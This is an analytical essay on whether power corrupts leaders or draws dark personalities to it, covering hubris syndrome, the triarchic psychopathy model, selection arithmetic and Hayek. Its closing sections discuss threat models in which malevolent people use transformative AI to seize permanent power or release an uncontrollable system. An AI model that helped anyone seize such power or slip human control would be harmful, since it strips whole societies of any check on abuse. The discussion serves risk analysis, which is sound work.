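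Power can therefore make leaders more narcissistic than other people without making anyone worse. Suppose two students both score 20 for narcissism at age 18. At 41, one is a supervisor and scores 17, while the other has never managed anyone and scores 14. Both scores have fallen, but the supervisor's has fallen less. Supervisors may hear less criticism than other employees, and so have less reason to revise a high opinion of themselves.

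But the job may not be the cause. Comparing people at 18 and 41 does not show whether their narcissism stopped falling before or after their promotion. Someone who was still very sure of himself at 30 may have got the job because of it. To find out, researchers would need to measure people every year or two and compare those who were promoted with similar colleagues who applied and were turned down.

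Most of these supervisors also had bosses of their own, so the study provides little evidence about what happens to people whom nobody can overrule, such as a founder who controls the board.

### Hubris syndrome

In 2009, David Owen, a physician and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that great power can cause a disorder they called "hubris syndrome." In their account, it develops in heads of government after they take office, especially if they hold great power for years with few constraints, and usually fades after they leave. They listed 14 symptoms, including contempt for advice, recklessness, speaking of oneself and the nation as if they were the same, and certainty that history or God will vindicate one's decisions.

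A leader has hubris syndrome if they show at least three of its symptoms, including at least one of the five that do not belong to any recognised personality disorder. Owen and Davidson reviewed American presidents and British prime ministers of the previous hundred years and excluded leaders whose behaviour another illness might explain. They concluded that David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher, Tony Blair and George W. Bush had developed the syndrome.

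The proposal can be tested against selection, because the symptoms should be absent before a leader takes office and weaker after the leader leaves. But Owen and Davidson wrote the criteria and applied them themselves, knowing how each leader's career had ended. Owen had been a politician under some of these prime ministers, which gave him first-hand knowledge of them but also political opinions about them.

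Half of the 14 symptoms are also symptoms of narcissistic personality disorder. A prime minister who has always been narcissistic could therefore seem to have been changed by power, unless there is good evidence of how she behaved before she gained it. Historians' ratings suggest that American presidents were already unusually narcissistic in the five years before they took office, although many had held power by then as governors or generals.

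Success could also produce some of the symptoms without any disorder. A leader who has won three elections after advisers predicted defeat has some reason to trust her own judgement over theirs. The apparent recovery after leaders leave office is also hard to interpret, because a former prime minister can no longer start a war or dismiss a minister, even if she is still reckless.

Hardly anyone has properly tested whether holding power makes people worse, mainly because so few people become heads of government and psychologists do not examine them before, during and after their time in office. Researchers could feasibly test it using letters, diaries and minutes of meetings. They could remove the names and dates, ask raters to score each document for hubris, and check whether leaders' scores rise in office and fall afterwards. They could do the same for politicians who narrowly lost, to see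 whether hubris increases with age anyway in people of similar ambition.

### Choosing better leaders or limiting their power

Selection and corruption can both occur, and each can strengthen the other. Mead and colleagues suggest a vicious circle in which narcissists gain power and power then makes them more narcissistic. Something similar may happen to torturers who come to enjoy violence with practice.

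The balance between selection and the effects of holding power matters most for deciding how to prevent abuse. If callous people gain power because they want it more or are better at getting it, organisations can protect themselves by checking how candidates treated people in earlier jobs. If power itself makes people worse, those checks protect less, because someone who was decent when appointed can come to mistreat people years later. Limits on how long leaders serve and what they can do without someone else's consent then matter more.

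Suppose that decent leaders abuse their power in 10 per cent of important decisions in their first year and callous leaders in 30 per cent, and that both figures rise by 5 percentage points a year. By their fifth year, the decent leaders abuse their power as often as the callous ones did in their first. Choosing decent leaders over callous ones cuts abuse by 20 percentage points in each of the first ten years, but by the tenth year the decent leaders abuse their power in 55 per cent of important decisions.

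In Bendahan's game, honest leaders began better but worsened about as much as the others. Sabey advises companies to select the right people or train them before giving them power. That makes sense if power only magnifies existing traits, but relying on it alone would be risky, because honesty gave leaders in the game so little protection.

Limits on authority help whether a leader was always callous or became so in office, because a leader who cannot act alone can do less harm. Term limits remove leaders before power has had long to change them, but they also create more vacancies, which give people who badly want power more chances to get it.

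## Which part of psychopathy leaders have more of: boldness or meanness

An employer who wants to keep callous people out of power has to distinguish them from people who are merely fearless. Many psychopathy questionnaires combine boldness (fearlessness) and meanness (callousness) into one score, so a high average among leaders could come from either. The largest survey to score them separately found that managers were bolder than other people but hardly more callous. The evidence of greater callousness comes mainly from researchers' ratings of autocrats, which did not measure boldness.

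### The three parts of the model

In *Triarchic conceptualization of psychopathy*, Patrick, Fowles and Krueger (2009) proposed the triarchic model to reconcile older descriptions of psychopaths that seemed to conflict. In 1941 the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described patients who came across as confident, likeable and well adjusted, and who hurt people through shallowness more than deliberate cruelty. Other writers of the time studied criminals and described cold, vicious people who exploited others. In *Operationalizing the Triarchic Conceptualization of Psychopathy*, Patrick (2010) argues that both Cleckley and these writers described people with poor self-control, but that Cleckley emphasised boldness and the others emphasised meanness.

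Patrick's questionnaire has 58 statements, each with four possible answers ranging from true to false. Each answer is worth 0 to 3 points, and the scores on the three scales add up to a total psychopathy score. The examples below come from PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol*, which reprints the questionnaire for researchers.

| Part | What it covers | Agreeing raises the score | Disagreeing raises the score |
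|---|---|---|---|
| Boldness (19 statements) | Social dominance, calm under pressure, a taste for risk and the unfamiliar | "I'm a born leader" | "I get scared easily" |
| Meanness (19) | Lack of empathy, exploiting others, cruelty, seeking excitement | "I don't mind if someone I dislike gets hurt" | "I sympathize with others' problems" |
| Disinhibition (20) | Impulsiveness, irresponsibility, hostility | "I jump into things without thinking" | "I keep appointments I make" |

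Besides callousness, the meanness scale includes items on taunting people and on having injured someone to see them in pain, which is sadism. A high score therefore does not show whether someone is indifferent to suffering or enjoys it.

Five of the 19 boldness statements are about leading or influencing people. Someone who runs a team may agree with them because of the job, so the questionnaire partly builds in a link between boldness and leadership.

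Boldness also supplies much of an ordinary person's psychopathy score. In *Social status as one key indicator of successful psychopathy*, Persson and Lilienfeld gave the questionnaire to 591 American adults, who averaged about 28 points for boldness, 10 for meanness and 12 for disinhibition. Someone with the highest possible boldness and no meanness or disinhibition would score 57, which is above the average total of 50.

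Patrick reports that meanness correlates with disinhibition at about 0.4 and with boldness at about 0.2, while boldness and disinhibition are almost unrelated. Leaders chosen purely for boldness would therefore be only slightly meaner than average, by about 0.2 standard deviations if they were one standard deviation bolder. However, Roy et al. (2025) report that the individual statements on these scales do not sort into the model's three groups.

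Patrick suggests that boldness and meanness can both grow out of a fearless temperament, and that punitive parenting or early abuse may make a fearless child mean. *Psychopathy and Pride* (Costello, Unterberger and colleagues, 2018) examines a similar idea from the psychologist David Lykken, who thought that heroes and psychopaths start with the same fearlessness, but that warm parenting or other good influences often steer the future heroes away from crime.

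### Does boldness belong in psychopathy?

Scott Lilienfeld and Patrick have both argued that boldness belongs in the definition of psychopathy. Without boldness, Persson and Lilienfeld write, psychopathy looks much like antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on irresponsible and rule-breaking behaviour. Patrick also compared his three scales with scores on the Psychopathy Checklist. Each scale alone correlated with the checklist at 0.2 to 0.3, while the three combined correlated with it at about 0.5. Boldness contributed mainly by predicting the items on charm, grandiosity and manipulation.

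The psychologists Joshua Miller and Donald Lynam reply that boldness is a feature of healthy personality. Their 2012 meta-analysis found no link between boldness and maladaptive behaviour, according to *Of Boldness and Badness* (Neo, Sellbom and colleagues, 2016). Neo and colleagues, who include Lilienfeld, object that the meta-analysis covered too little of the relevant evidence.

Later research on harmful conduct mostly supports the critics. Knowable Magazine's *The psychopathic path to success* describes a 2021 study of more than 1,000 students in which meanness and disinhibition accounted for differences in aggression, rule-breaking and drug-taking, while boldness was largely irrelevant. *The Relation Between Psychopathy and Sexual Aggression* (2025) pooled studies that used different psychopathy measures. The more a measure covered boldness, the weaker its link with sexual aggression.

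Persson and Lilienfeld's own data also show why critics regard boldness as healthy. Bolder people tended to have fewer problems with identity, self-direction, empathy and intimacy (a correlation of −0.41), while people who were meaner or more disinhibited tended to have more (0.54 and 0.68, respectively).

*Associations between triarchic traits and mental health symptoms* (2025) found some contrary evidence. Boldness predicted more antisocial behaviour and substance problems, while meanness predicted neither. The surprising result for meanness may have arisen because the analysis also included disinhibition, which overlaps with meanness.

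Patrick told Knowable Magazine that boldness may help mean or impulsive people stay out of trouble by letting them charm and use others. If so, boldness need not predict crime, but it should change how mean or disinhibited people behave. In a study of 343 working adults, Neo and colleagues found no sign that boldness made mean people more likely to use threats and other hard tactics, or disinhibited people more likely to misbehave at work. The sample was small for detecting such combined effects, but Anderson and colleagues likewise found that graduates who were both disagreeable and extraverted gained no extra power.

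If a group of leaders is bolder than the public but no meaner, Patrick and Lilienfeld would say they have more of one psychopathic trait, while Miller and Lynam would say they are only more confident and harder to frighten. Neither side would call a bold but kind leader a psychopath, since Persson and Lilienfeld say that the full condition requires all three parts. On either view, a claim that leaders are psychopaths needs evidence that they are mean.

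### Managers are bolder but hardly colder

*Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* (Lilienfeld, Latzman and colleagues, 2014) provides the most useful comparison of managers with other people. It reports the online survey in which managers and people in dangerous jobs reported more psychopathic traits. The survey scored fearless dominance and coldheartedness separately. Coldheartedness means a lack of empathy, guilt, love and loyalty, and overlaps with meanness. The table shows how many standard deviations higher each group scored.

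| Trait | People who had managed, against those who had not | Dangerous jobs, against other jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Fearless dominance | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Self-centred impulsivity | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| Coldheartedness | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Total score | 0.21 | 0.51 |

People with management experience scored about five points higher on psychopathy overall, and almost four of those points came from fearless dominance. The difference in coldheartedness was small enough to be due to chance. People in dangerous jobs scored higher on both traits, but only 87 respondents had such jobs.

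Bolder people in this survey tended to be colder, with a correlation of 0.53 between fearless dominance and coldheartedness. If managers had differed from people who had never managed anyone only in boldness, they should have been about 0.19 standard deviations colder. The actual difference was 0.05, so managers were probably a little warmer than equally bold non-managers.

Sex is unlikely to explain the result. Men scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than women on both boldness and coldheartedness, so a higher proportion of men among the managers would have raised both scores.

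The result for self-centred impulsivity does not rule out that managers are more exploitative than others. The score combines a readiness to exploit people with a failure to plan ahead, so if managers are also better organised, the two differences could cancel out.

The sample was also unusual. Respondents found the survey through a magazine article called "Wisdom from Psychopaths", and on average they were 0.88 standard deviations colder than the questionnaire's reference group. Almost two-thirds said they had been managers, but the question's definition of a manager included anyone who had headed a group project. The survey therefore shows little about people who run large organisations.

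Knowable Magazine describes a 2016 study of an Australian advertising agency in which senior executives scored higher than junior staff on psychopathic behaviour. This is some evidence that executives are colder, but the measure covered charm and calm as well as egocentricity and lack of remorse, so the higher scores alone do not establish whether the executives had more boldness or more meanness.

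Social status shows a pattern similar to the one among managers. Persson and Lilienfeld measured status by combining education, household income and where people placed themselves on a ten-rung social ladder. Status correlated with boldness at 0.20, with meanness at −0.04 and with disinhibition at −0.18. Its correlation with the total psychopathy score was 0.00, because the positive correlation with boldness and the negative one with disinhibition cancelled out.

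The link between boldness and status may partly reflect self-esteem. It was stronger for the social ladder (0.26) than for income (0.14) or education (0.11). For one of the boldness statements, people rate whether they compare well with others, which is close to rating where they stand on the ladder.

### How bold and mean managers behave

Neo and colleagues asked 343 working adults, about 39 per cent of them managers or supervisors, how they behaved at work and what they would do in four business dilemmas. In one, they could save their company money by dumping toxic waste in a river. In another, they could offer a factory inspector access to a golf club in return for a better report.

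Bolder people reported more active and inspiring leadership (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) and a greater liking for teamwork (0.57). Meaner people were more willing to act unethically (0.61) and relied more on threats and similar tactics (0.51). Disinhibited people reported more theft, absence and abuse (0.58), and were more likely to lead passively, waiting to act until something went wrong (0.68).

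Meanness and disinhibition correlated at 0.82, so these results separate boldness from the other two traits better than they separate those two from each other. Before the researchers controlled for the other traits, bolder people were slightly more willing to act unethically (0.19).

The study also supports the triarchic model less than it seems to. Neo and colleagues excluded 139 people whose first language was not English because the three traits correlated differently in that group than they expected from earlier research. Participants also rated their own behaviour, and a confident person may describe himself as an inspiring leader even if his staff disagree.

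Sutton and colleagues surveyed managers and employees and found that a manager's boldness mostly benefits the manager. Managers who rated themselves as bolder reported better well-being and job performance four weeks later, but employees' ratings of their manager's boldness did not predict improvement in their own well-being, engagement or performance. Employees with meaner managers were less engaged a month later and more burnt out.

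Those employees also reported far more abuse from managers they rated as mean. The correlation was above 0.7, which is so high that the two questionnaires may be measuring nearly the same thing. An employee whose manager humiliates him will probably also rate that manager as mean.

Boldness may also help only people who have other skills. Kranefeld and Blickle (2022), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly?*, studied 477 pairs of workers and colleagues. The link between boldness and job performance depended on political skill, the ability to understand and influence people at work.

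Mean leaders seem to do more harm when they have more power. Hedrih (2023), in *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds*, describes Iris Kranefeld's research on 281 leaders in Germany. The leaders rated their own meanness and their control over things like pay rises and promotions, and their subordinates rated the team's performance. Meanness had no overall link with team performance, but among leaders with a lot of power, the meaner ones had worse-performing teams.

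Kranefeld had expected leaders high in meanness to perform badly regardless of how much power they had. She found that leaders with few psychopathic traits tended to perform better when they had more power, which fits the view that power magnifies people's existing traits. However, the leaders chose their own raters, and only 11 per cent of the leaders were in upper management.

If Kranefeld is right, meanness could do a great deal of harm at the top even if it is no more common there, because a mean chief executive can decide hundreds of careers. An equally mean supervisor who cannot set anyone's pay may do little damage.

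### Three models of successful psychopathy

Researchers who study "successful psychopaths" disagree about what counts as success. In PsyPost's *Is the successful psychopath a myth or reality*, Lilienfeld lists several definitions, including fame and fortune, behaviour that benefits society, and merely avoiding serious antisocial behaviour. Lilienfeld, Watts and Smith (2015), in *Successful Psychopathy*, review three models of how it might arise:

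- **Differential severity**: successful psychopaths have the same traits as unsuccessful ones, but in a milder form. Leaders should then have moderately raised scores on every part, and performance should fall off at high scores.
- **Moderated expression**: successful psychopaths have the same traits at full strength, but something else, such as intelligence, self-control or a good upbringing, keeps them out of trouble. Leaders could then be as mean as prisoners.
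- **Differential configuration**: successful psychopaths have a different mix of traits, with more boldness and less disinhibition. Leaders should then be bold, and could be mean or kind.

*Psychopathy and leadership effectiveness* tested these models, and four combinations of them, against subordinates' ratings of leaders' charisma and job performance. The researchers found no curved relationships, which counts against differential severity. Moderated expression requires other characteristics to change the effects of psychopathic traits, and the study found little sign of this. Different parts of psychopathy had different effects, which supports differential configuration.

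However, the test was about how well people lead, and the mix of traits that makes a good leader may not be the one that gets people promoted.

Moderated expression does better at explaining who commits crimes. Sellbom, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of the moderated-expression and differential configuration hypotheses*, found that meanness was more strongly linked to criminality in people who were also disinhibited or misused drugs or alcohol. A person with good self-control may therefore avoid prison despite being just as mean as someone who is imprisoned. Such a person could reach a senior post if he were also bold, but the survey of managers suggests that most managers are not like this.

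### Comparing managers, presidents, candidates and autocrats

The table compares the main groups of leaders. Differences are in standard deviations.

| Group | Trait measured | Comparison group | Boldness | Callousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers in the online survey | Fearless dominance and coldheartedness, self-rated | People who had never managed | Raised (0.36) | Not clearly raised (0.05) |
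| Babiak's 203 corporate staff | Total checklist score | General public | Not scored separately | Not shown; more very high totals, but a slightly lower average |
| American presidents | Traits estimated from biographers' ratings | General public | Probably raised (0.42) | Uncertain; interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy raised (0.74) |
| Candidates in national elections | Remorse and callousness, rated by scholars | None outside politics | Not measured | Unknown |
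| Elected autocrats | Remorse and callousness, rated by scholars | Other candidates | Not measured | Raised (1.2; 0.8 against right-wing candidates) |

Only boldness is clearly higher among ordinary managers. Anderson's study of graduates is consistent with this, since extraversion predicted who gained power but disagreeableness, which is close to meanness, did not. A few managers may still be very callous, as some of those Babiak studied seem to have been, without noticeably raising the average.

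Presidents are the hardest to judge because a vain, charming president could score high on the interpersonal and emotional traits of psychopathy without being especially callous.

The evidence of callousness is strongest for elected autocrats, but it shows only their reputation among scholars who knew their records. Convicted officers from Pinochet's regime also scored high on callousness, though the person who assessed them knew their crimes.

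Becoming a dictator may require callousness as well as the boldness that is enough to become a manager, or the two groups may appear to differ because researchers used different methods to study them. Managers described themselves and could have concealed their callousness. Scholars rated the autocrats but were not asked about boldness. Researchers could check whether the difference remains by having the same scholars rate autocrats, democratic leaders and defeated rivals on both traits, using only accounts of their conduct before they held power.

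## How far competition for power could raise the share of dark personalities

Elected autocrats may be more callous than managers because callousness helps more in a struggle for power in an unstable country than in a career at a firm. If so, callous people could be far more common at the very top than among the public, even though studies of ordinary organisations find only weak links between dark traits and success. The size of the difference depends on how strongly the contest favours callous people and how many competitors it eliminates.

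### The selection argument and its weak points

According to the selection argument, people with dark traits want power more than others do, scruples make power harder to win, and each round of competition removes more of the scrupulous people.

Surveys give some support to the claim about ambition, since people with dark traits are more likely to say they have thought about running for office. Ambition may decide who stands for the town council, but nearly everyone who comes close to high office wants it badly, so ambition does little to distinguish the candidates at that level. A stronger desire for power should therefore raise the share of dark personalities mainly in the early rounds of competition.

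Someone willing to lie, betray or kill has more options than an honest rival, but scruples win allies. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that people reluctant to murder or betray are at a considerable disadvantage where politics is unstable and the rule of law is absent. Still, few people reach the top alone, and allies want someone who will keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit them. Ruthless people can pretend to be loyal, but they may have to keep up the pretence for decades. Among the graduates whom Anderson and colleagues followed for 14 years, disagreeable people gained no advantage.

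Scruples may also become more or less of a disadvantage over time. In the comments on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, one reader suggests that firms reward ruthlessness less than they did a century ago, especially firms that rely on highly skilled staff. A co-author replies that executives may only have become better at public relations, and gives nineteenth-century child labour as an example of scruples being a disadvantage in the market. Companies that refused on principle to employ children presumably went bankrupt more often, because their competitors had cheaper workers.

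The claim about repeated rounds is the most powerful part of the argument because small advantages compound. Suppose that one competitor in 100 is unscrupulous, half of all competitors drop out in each round, and unscrupulous people are 10 per cent more likely than others to survive each round. After 13 rounds, about one competitor in 8,000 remains, and 3.4 per cent of the survivors are unscrupulous. If the advantage is 20 per cent in each round, almost 10 per cent of the survivors are unscrupulous.

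But the advantage may not last through every round. Narcissists tend to impress strangers and then lose their appeal, and a reputation for treachery takes time to spread. If unscrupulous people were 10 per cent more likely to survive the first seven rounds and 10 per cent less likely to survive the last six, their share would end up at about 1 per cent, where it started.

Althaus and Baumann point out that rulers chosen by lot or by inheritance, who don't have to compete for power, should be malevolent about as often as the general population. They add that a good selection procedure could do better than a lottery by screening out malevolent people.

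### Hayek on why the worst get on top

The classic version of the argument is *Why the Worst Get on Top* (Hayek, 1944), a chapter of the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*. Hayek was answering people who thought that the totalitarian states of the time had been set up by thugs only by chance, and that decent people could run the same system for the good of all.

Hayek replies that such a state needs officials to do things everyone knows are bad in themselves, such as running concentration camps, spying and deceiving the public. People with ordinary morals are reluctant to do this work, so "the readiness to do bad things becomes a path to promotion and power". They also have little reason to want the top posts, which are risky and satisfy little except a desire for power. Hayek cites the economist Frank Knight, who thought people who disliked power were about as likely to run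 such a state as a tender-hearted person was to become whipping-master on a slave plantation.

The chapter also explains why a would-be dictator attracts bad followers. He needs a large group that agrees on everything, and Hayek thinks he will find it among people with low standards, people who believe whatever they hear often enough, and people who share a hatred of some enemy. This part is weaker because Hayek offers little evidence that educated people are harder to unite, and some professors and officers readily joined such movements in the 1930s.

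Research on state violence partly supports Hayek's account of promotion. Among the officers convicted of crimes under Pinochet, the generals were more callous and manipulative than the junior men. In Argentina, however, officers with poor grades seem to have joined the secret police to rescue their careers, so willingness to do terrible things can come from ambition as well as character. Hayek writes that the ideal official in a totalitarian state has no convictions and is completely committed to the leader, which could describe a timid conformist as easily as a psychopath.

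Hayek was also writing only about totalitarian states. Few promotions in a firm or a democracy depend on a willingness to be cruel, so his chapter gives little reason to expect the worst people to rise in either.

### Firms, elections, purges and coups

Contests for power reward different traits because different people decide who wins and they know different things about the competitors.

In a firm, bosses decide whom to promote, usually after working with the candidates. Confidence and fluency help, as they did for some of the managers Babiak studied, but impulsive people are likely to make serious mistakes and lose their jobs. A callous manager can still rise if he charms his superiors and shows contempt only to his staff.

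Voters in a national election choose among people they will never meet, so a talent for attracting attention matters more and the opinion of former colleagues matters less. This should suit narcissists better than openly callous people, whom many voters dislike.

In a purge, a ruler or faction removes rivals by dismissing, imprisoning or killing them. Showing off is dangerous because it marks a person as a threat. The people most likely to survive hide their ambitions and denounce a friend before the friend can denounce them. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* describes a similar view that one author formed from reading about Stalin and Mao. In this account, the two men rose partly because colleagues thought they were modest and underestimated their ruthlessness.

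A coup requires nerve and a willingness to kill, but the plotters must also trust one another with their lives. They may not tell a person known for betraying friends about the plot, and a plotter who can't keep a secret can get them all killed.

Coups can also make later rulers more violent. A reader commenting on *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* imagines a new dictator who refuses to kill generals who might overthrow him, and is killed as a result. The third or fourth dictator will either object less to killing or have decided that he would rather kill than die. A purge that looks like the work of a psychopath may therefore be partly a response to what happened to earlier rulers. The same reader notes that many leaders step down when they lose support, which suggests that personality still matters.

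### What a given correlation does to the share at the top

A calculation shows how a weak correlation between a dark trait and success can make the trait more common among leaders. Suppose each person in a population has one score for the trait and another for success in the contest for power, and that both scores follow a bell curve. The scores are measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is *r*. The leaders are the fraction *p* of the population with the highest success scores.

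1. **Find how successful the average leader is.** Divide the height of the bell curve at the cutoff for leadership by *p*. The result is the selection intensity. If leaders are one person in 10,000, the cutoff is 3.72 standard deviations above average and the selection intensity is 3.96.
2. **Multiply the selection intensity by *r*.** This gives the leaders' average on the dark trait. If *r* is 0.2, it is 0.2 × 3.96, or 0.79 standard deviations above the public's.
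3. **Count the leaders above a fixed level of the trait.** One person in 100 scores at least 2.33 standard deviations above the public's average. For the leaders, that level is only 1.53 above their own average. Their scores also vary slightly less than the public's, with a standard deviation of 0.98, and about 5.9 per cent of them reach it.

The table repeats these steps for other correlations and other kinds of leader. Each figure is the share of leaders who reach a level of the trait found in 1 per cent of the public.

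| Leaders are | *r* = 0.07 | *r* = 0.2 | *r* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.6% | 3.4% | 5.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| 1 in a million | 2.4% | 8.6% | 18.9% |

A weak correlation of 0.07, similar to the one between psychopathy and becoming a leader, accounts for only about half of 1 per cent of the differences in success. Yet it doubles the share of high scorers among leaders when only one person in 10,000 becomes one. A correlation of 0.2 is a little above the corrected figure for narcissism, and 0.3 is close to the figure for extraversion. Even at 0.3, about 88 per cent of these leaders would not be high scorers. The interval for disagreeable graduates, about −0.04 to 0.11, would imply that between 0.6 and 3 per cent of leaders are high scorers.

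These figures are an illustration, and several things could make the true shares quite different.

Measurement error usually makes a correlation look weaker than it is. If random error accounted for half the variation in both the personality scores and the measure of success, a true correlation of 0.14 would show up as 0.07. Using the true correlation would raise the estimated share of high scorers among leaders who are one in 10,000 from 2 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Error can also make a correlation look stronger than it is, as when biographers or scholars judge a leader's character knowing how far he rose.

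The calculation also assumes that each increase in the trait helps, or hurts, by the same amount. Landay and colleagues found slightly curved relationships for psychopathy. If a moderate amount helps and a large amount hurts, the average leader could score higher than the average member of the public, even though the most extreme people almost never reach the top.

The largest uncertainty is whether correlations found in students and employees also hold among heads of government. The link could be stronger at the top because the prizes are larger, or weaker because the remaining competitors are all tough already. Even at a lower level, the calculation does not fit Babiak's managers. They included more very high scorers than the comparison group but had a slightly lower average, and two bell curves linked by a single correlation cannot produce both results.

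### Althaus and Baumann on malevolent people and AI

David Althaus and Tobias Baumann apply the selection argument to the long-term future. They use "malevolent" for people who show clear signs of at least some highly elevated dark tetrad traits. They argue that such people often rise to power, with Hitler, Stalin and Mao as their main examples. A malevolent person might therefore one day control a very powerful technology, such as transformative AI (AI capable of remaking society).

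They describe several ways this could end badly. A reckless leader of an AI project might ignore warning signs and release a system that nobody can control. People who readily make threats could turn a dispute into a catastrophe. A dictator with obedient AI and a way to avoid death might rule the world permanently.

Althaus and Baumann are more cautious than some people who cite them. They write that people with dark traits "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. They say there is fairly weak evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism, and accept that ideology and instability may have mattered more than personality in past atrocities. They also note that historians may notice dark traits more readily in leaders who did great harm.

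Althaus and Baumann cite studies as evidence that dark personalities are overrepresented among leaders. Some of these studies support that claim less than they seem to, because their clearest findings about managers and presidents concern boldness, and a bold leader need not be malevolent in Althaus and Baumann's sense.

They could reply that the studies miss the most dangerous people, who are callous and manipulative but have good self-control, so they avoid prison, never see a therapist and lie on questionnaires. This is plausible but makes the claim hard to test, because a low measured rate could mean either that such people are rare or that they hide well.

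One reader of the essay objects that institutions explain dictators' behavior better than personality does. A dictator depends on a small group of generals or party bosses, so he can stay in power by rewarding them and neglecting everyone else, whatever his character. The reader cites research finding that dictatorships with several parties torture more than those that ban parties. Another participant in the discussion replies that the difference is only about 0.3 standard deviations, which leaves plenty of room for personality to matter. The first reader also suggests that malevolent leaders in democracies may kill fewer people because they gain little from killing, which would mean that democracies restrain such leaders without necessarily choosing better ones.

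People also disagree about whether groups benefit from leaders with dark traits. If such leaders are good at motivating followers and taking risks, a political movement that excludes them may lose to one that doesn't. One of the essay's authors considers this a serious worry. But a reader suggests that dark traits may be "parasitical", helping people push aside more useful colleagues without achieving anything extra. If so, a movement could benefit from excluding people with these traits even if its rivals didn't exclude them.

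The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours says in its short profile *Risks from malevolent actors* that the size of the problem is unclear and that it knows of very little work on the subject.

### Which leaders a controller of AI would resemble

Estimates of how likely a future controller of AI is to have dark traits depend heavily on which leaders serve as the model. The table applies the same 1 per cent test to the gaps found in studies of each group, assuming bell curves with equal spread.

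| The controller resembles | Measured gap, in standard deviations | Share reaching a level found in 1% of the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A founder of a small business | Narcissism: from 0.12 below to 0.06 above employees | 0.7 to 1.2% |
| An American president | Narcissism: 0.78 above the public | 6% |
| An elected autocrat | Callousness: 0.8 to 1.2 above other candidates | 6 to 13% |
| Someone who seizes power | Not measured | Unknown |

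The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different traits and comparison groups. The scholars who rated the autocrats knew their records, which probably raised the scores. Still, the choice of model can change the answer about tenfold. Founders may be a poor model for the head of an AI company, since those in these studies mostly ran small firms and had not beaten thousands of rivals to control of a powerful technology.

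Seizing power filters people further, because most who could try would not. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Centre for AI Strategy in Oxford, expects that a person who used AI to take over the world would have dark-triad traits, because people vary greatly in kindness and few kind people would make the attempt. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10 per cent over the next 30 years, according to *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

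Willingness to seize power could matter more than all the earlier filters. Suppose that 100 people are in a position to seize power and six of them are very callous. If one in ten of the callous people would try, compared with one in 100 of the others, about 39 per cent of those who tried would be callous. If the callous were only twice as likely to try, the figure would be 11 per cent. Nobody has measured how much more likely callous people are to try, and someone who isn't callous might also seize power, out of idealism or fear that a rival will do it first.

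AI could also remove the need for human cooperation, which has limited past coups. A general needs officers who trust him, and soldiers can refuse to fire. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson describes a future in which a tiny number of people have extreme control over very powerful AI. A coup might then succeed even if its leader could not win human allies.

### Narcissism and the wish to cause suffering

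Even a correct count of dark personalities would not show how many leaders want other people to suffer, because an extreme narcissist can qualify as malevolent under Althaus and Baumann's definition without being sadistic. Such a leader may want crowds to adore him, and one way to win their adoration is to improve their lives.

Competition increases the share of people with a rare trait by a larger factor than it does for a common one, but the trait can still be rare among leaders. Suppose that one person in 10,000 has a strong wish to cause suffering, and that this wish correlates with success at 0.2. If one person in 10,000 becomes a leader, about one leader in 700 would have it. That is 14 times the rate among the public, but far below the 5.9 per cent of leaders who would have a trait level found in one person in 100. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, because the main studies of who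 becomes a leader did not measure sadism. Open cruelty could just as well make people less likely to succeed.

Choosing leaders for narcissism would also bring in some sadists, because the dark traits overlap. Among students, the correlation between narcissism and sadism ranges from 0.20 to 0.51. If the same held for the public, leaders who were selected only for narcissism and averaged 0.78 standard deviations above the public on it would average 0.16 to 0.40 standard deviations above the public on sadism.

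A leader who isn't a sadist could still cause a catastrophe, for example by starting a nuclear war out of vanity or recklessness. One reader of Althaus and Baumann's essay doubts that sadism is worse for the long-term future than the other dark traits, and one of its authors agrees that this is unclear. *Sadism and s-risks from first principles*, an essay on preventing suffering on an astronomical scale, treats the power of sadism as a separate factor from the power of other preferences that could lead to such suffering.

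A ruler's motives for mistreating people would matter most once he had no rivals left. In *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, Davidson notes that people with dark traits often behave badly to get something else, and that someone who already ruled the world amid great abundance would have less reason to mistreat anyone. A ruler who wanted revenge or enjoyed cruelty would still have a reason, and Althaus and Baumann warn that nobody would be left to restrain him.
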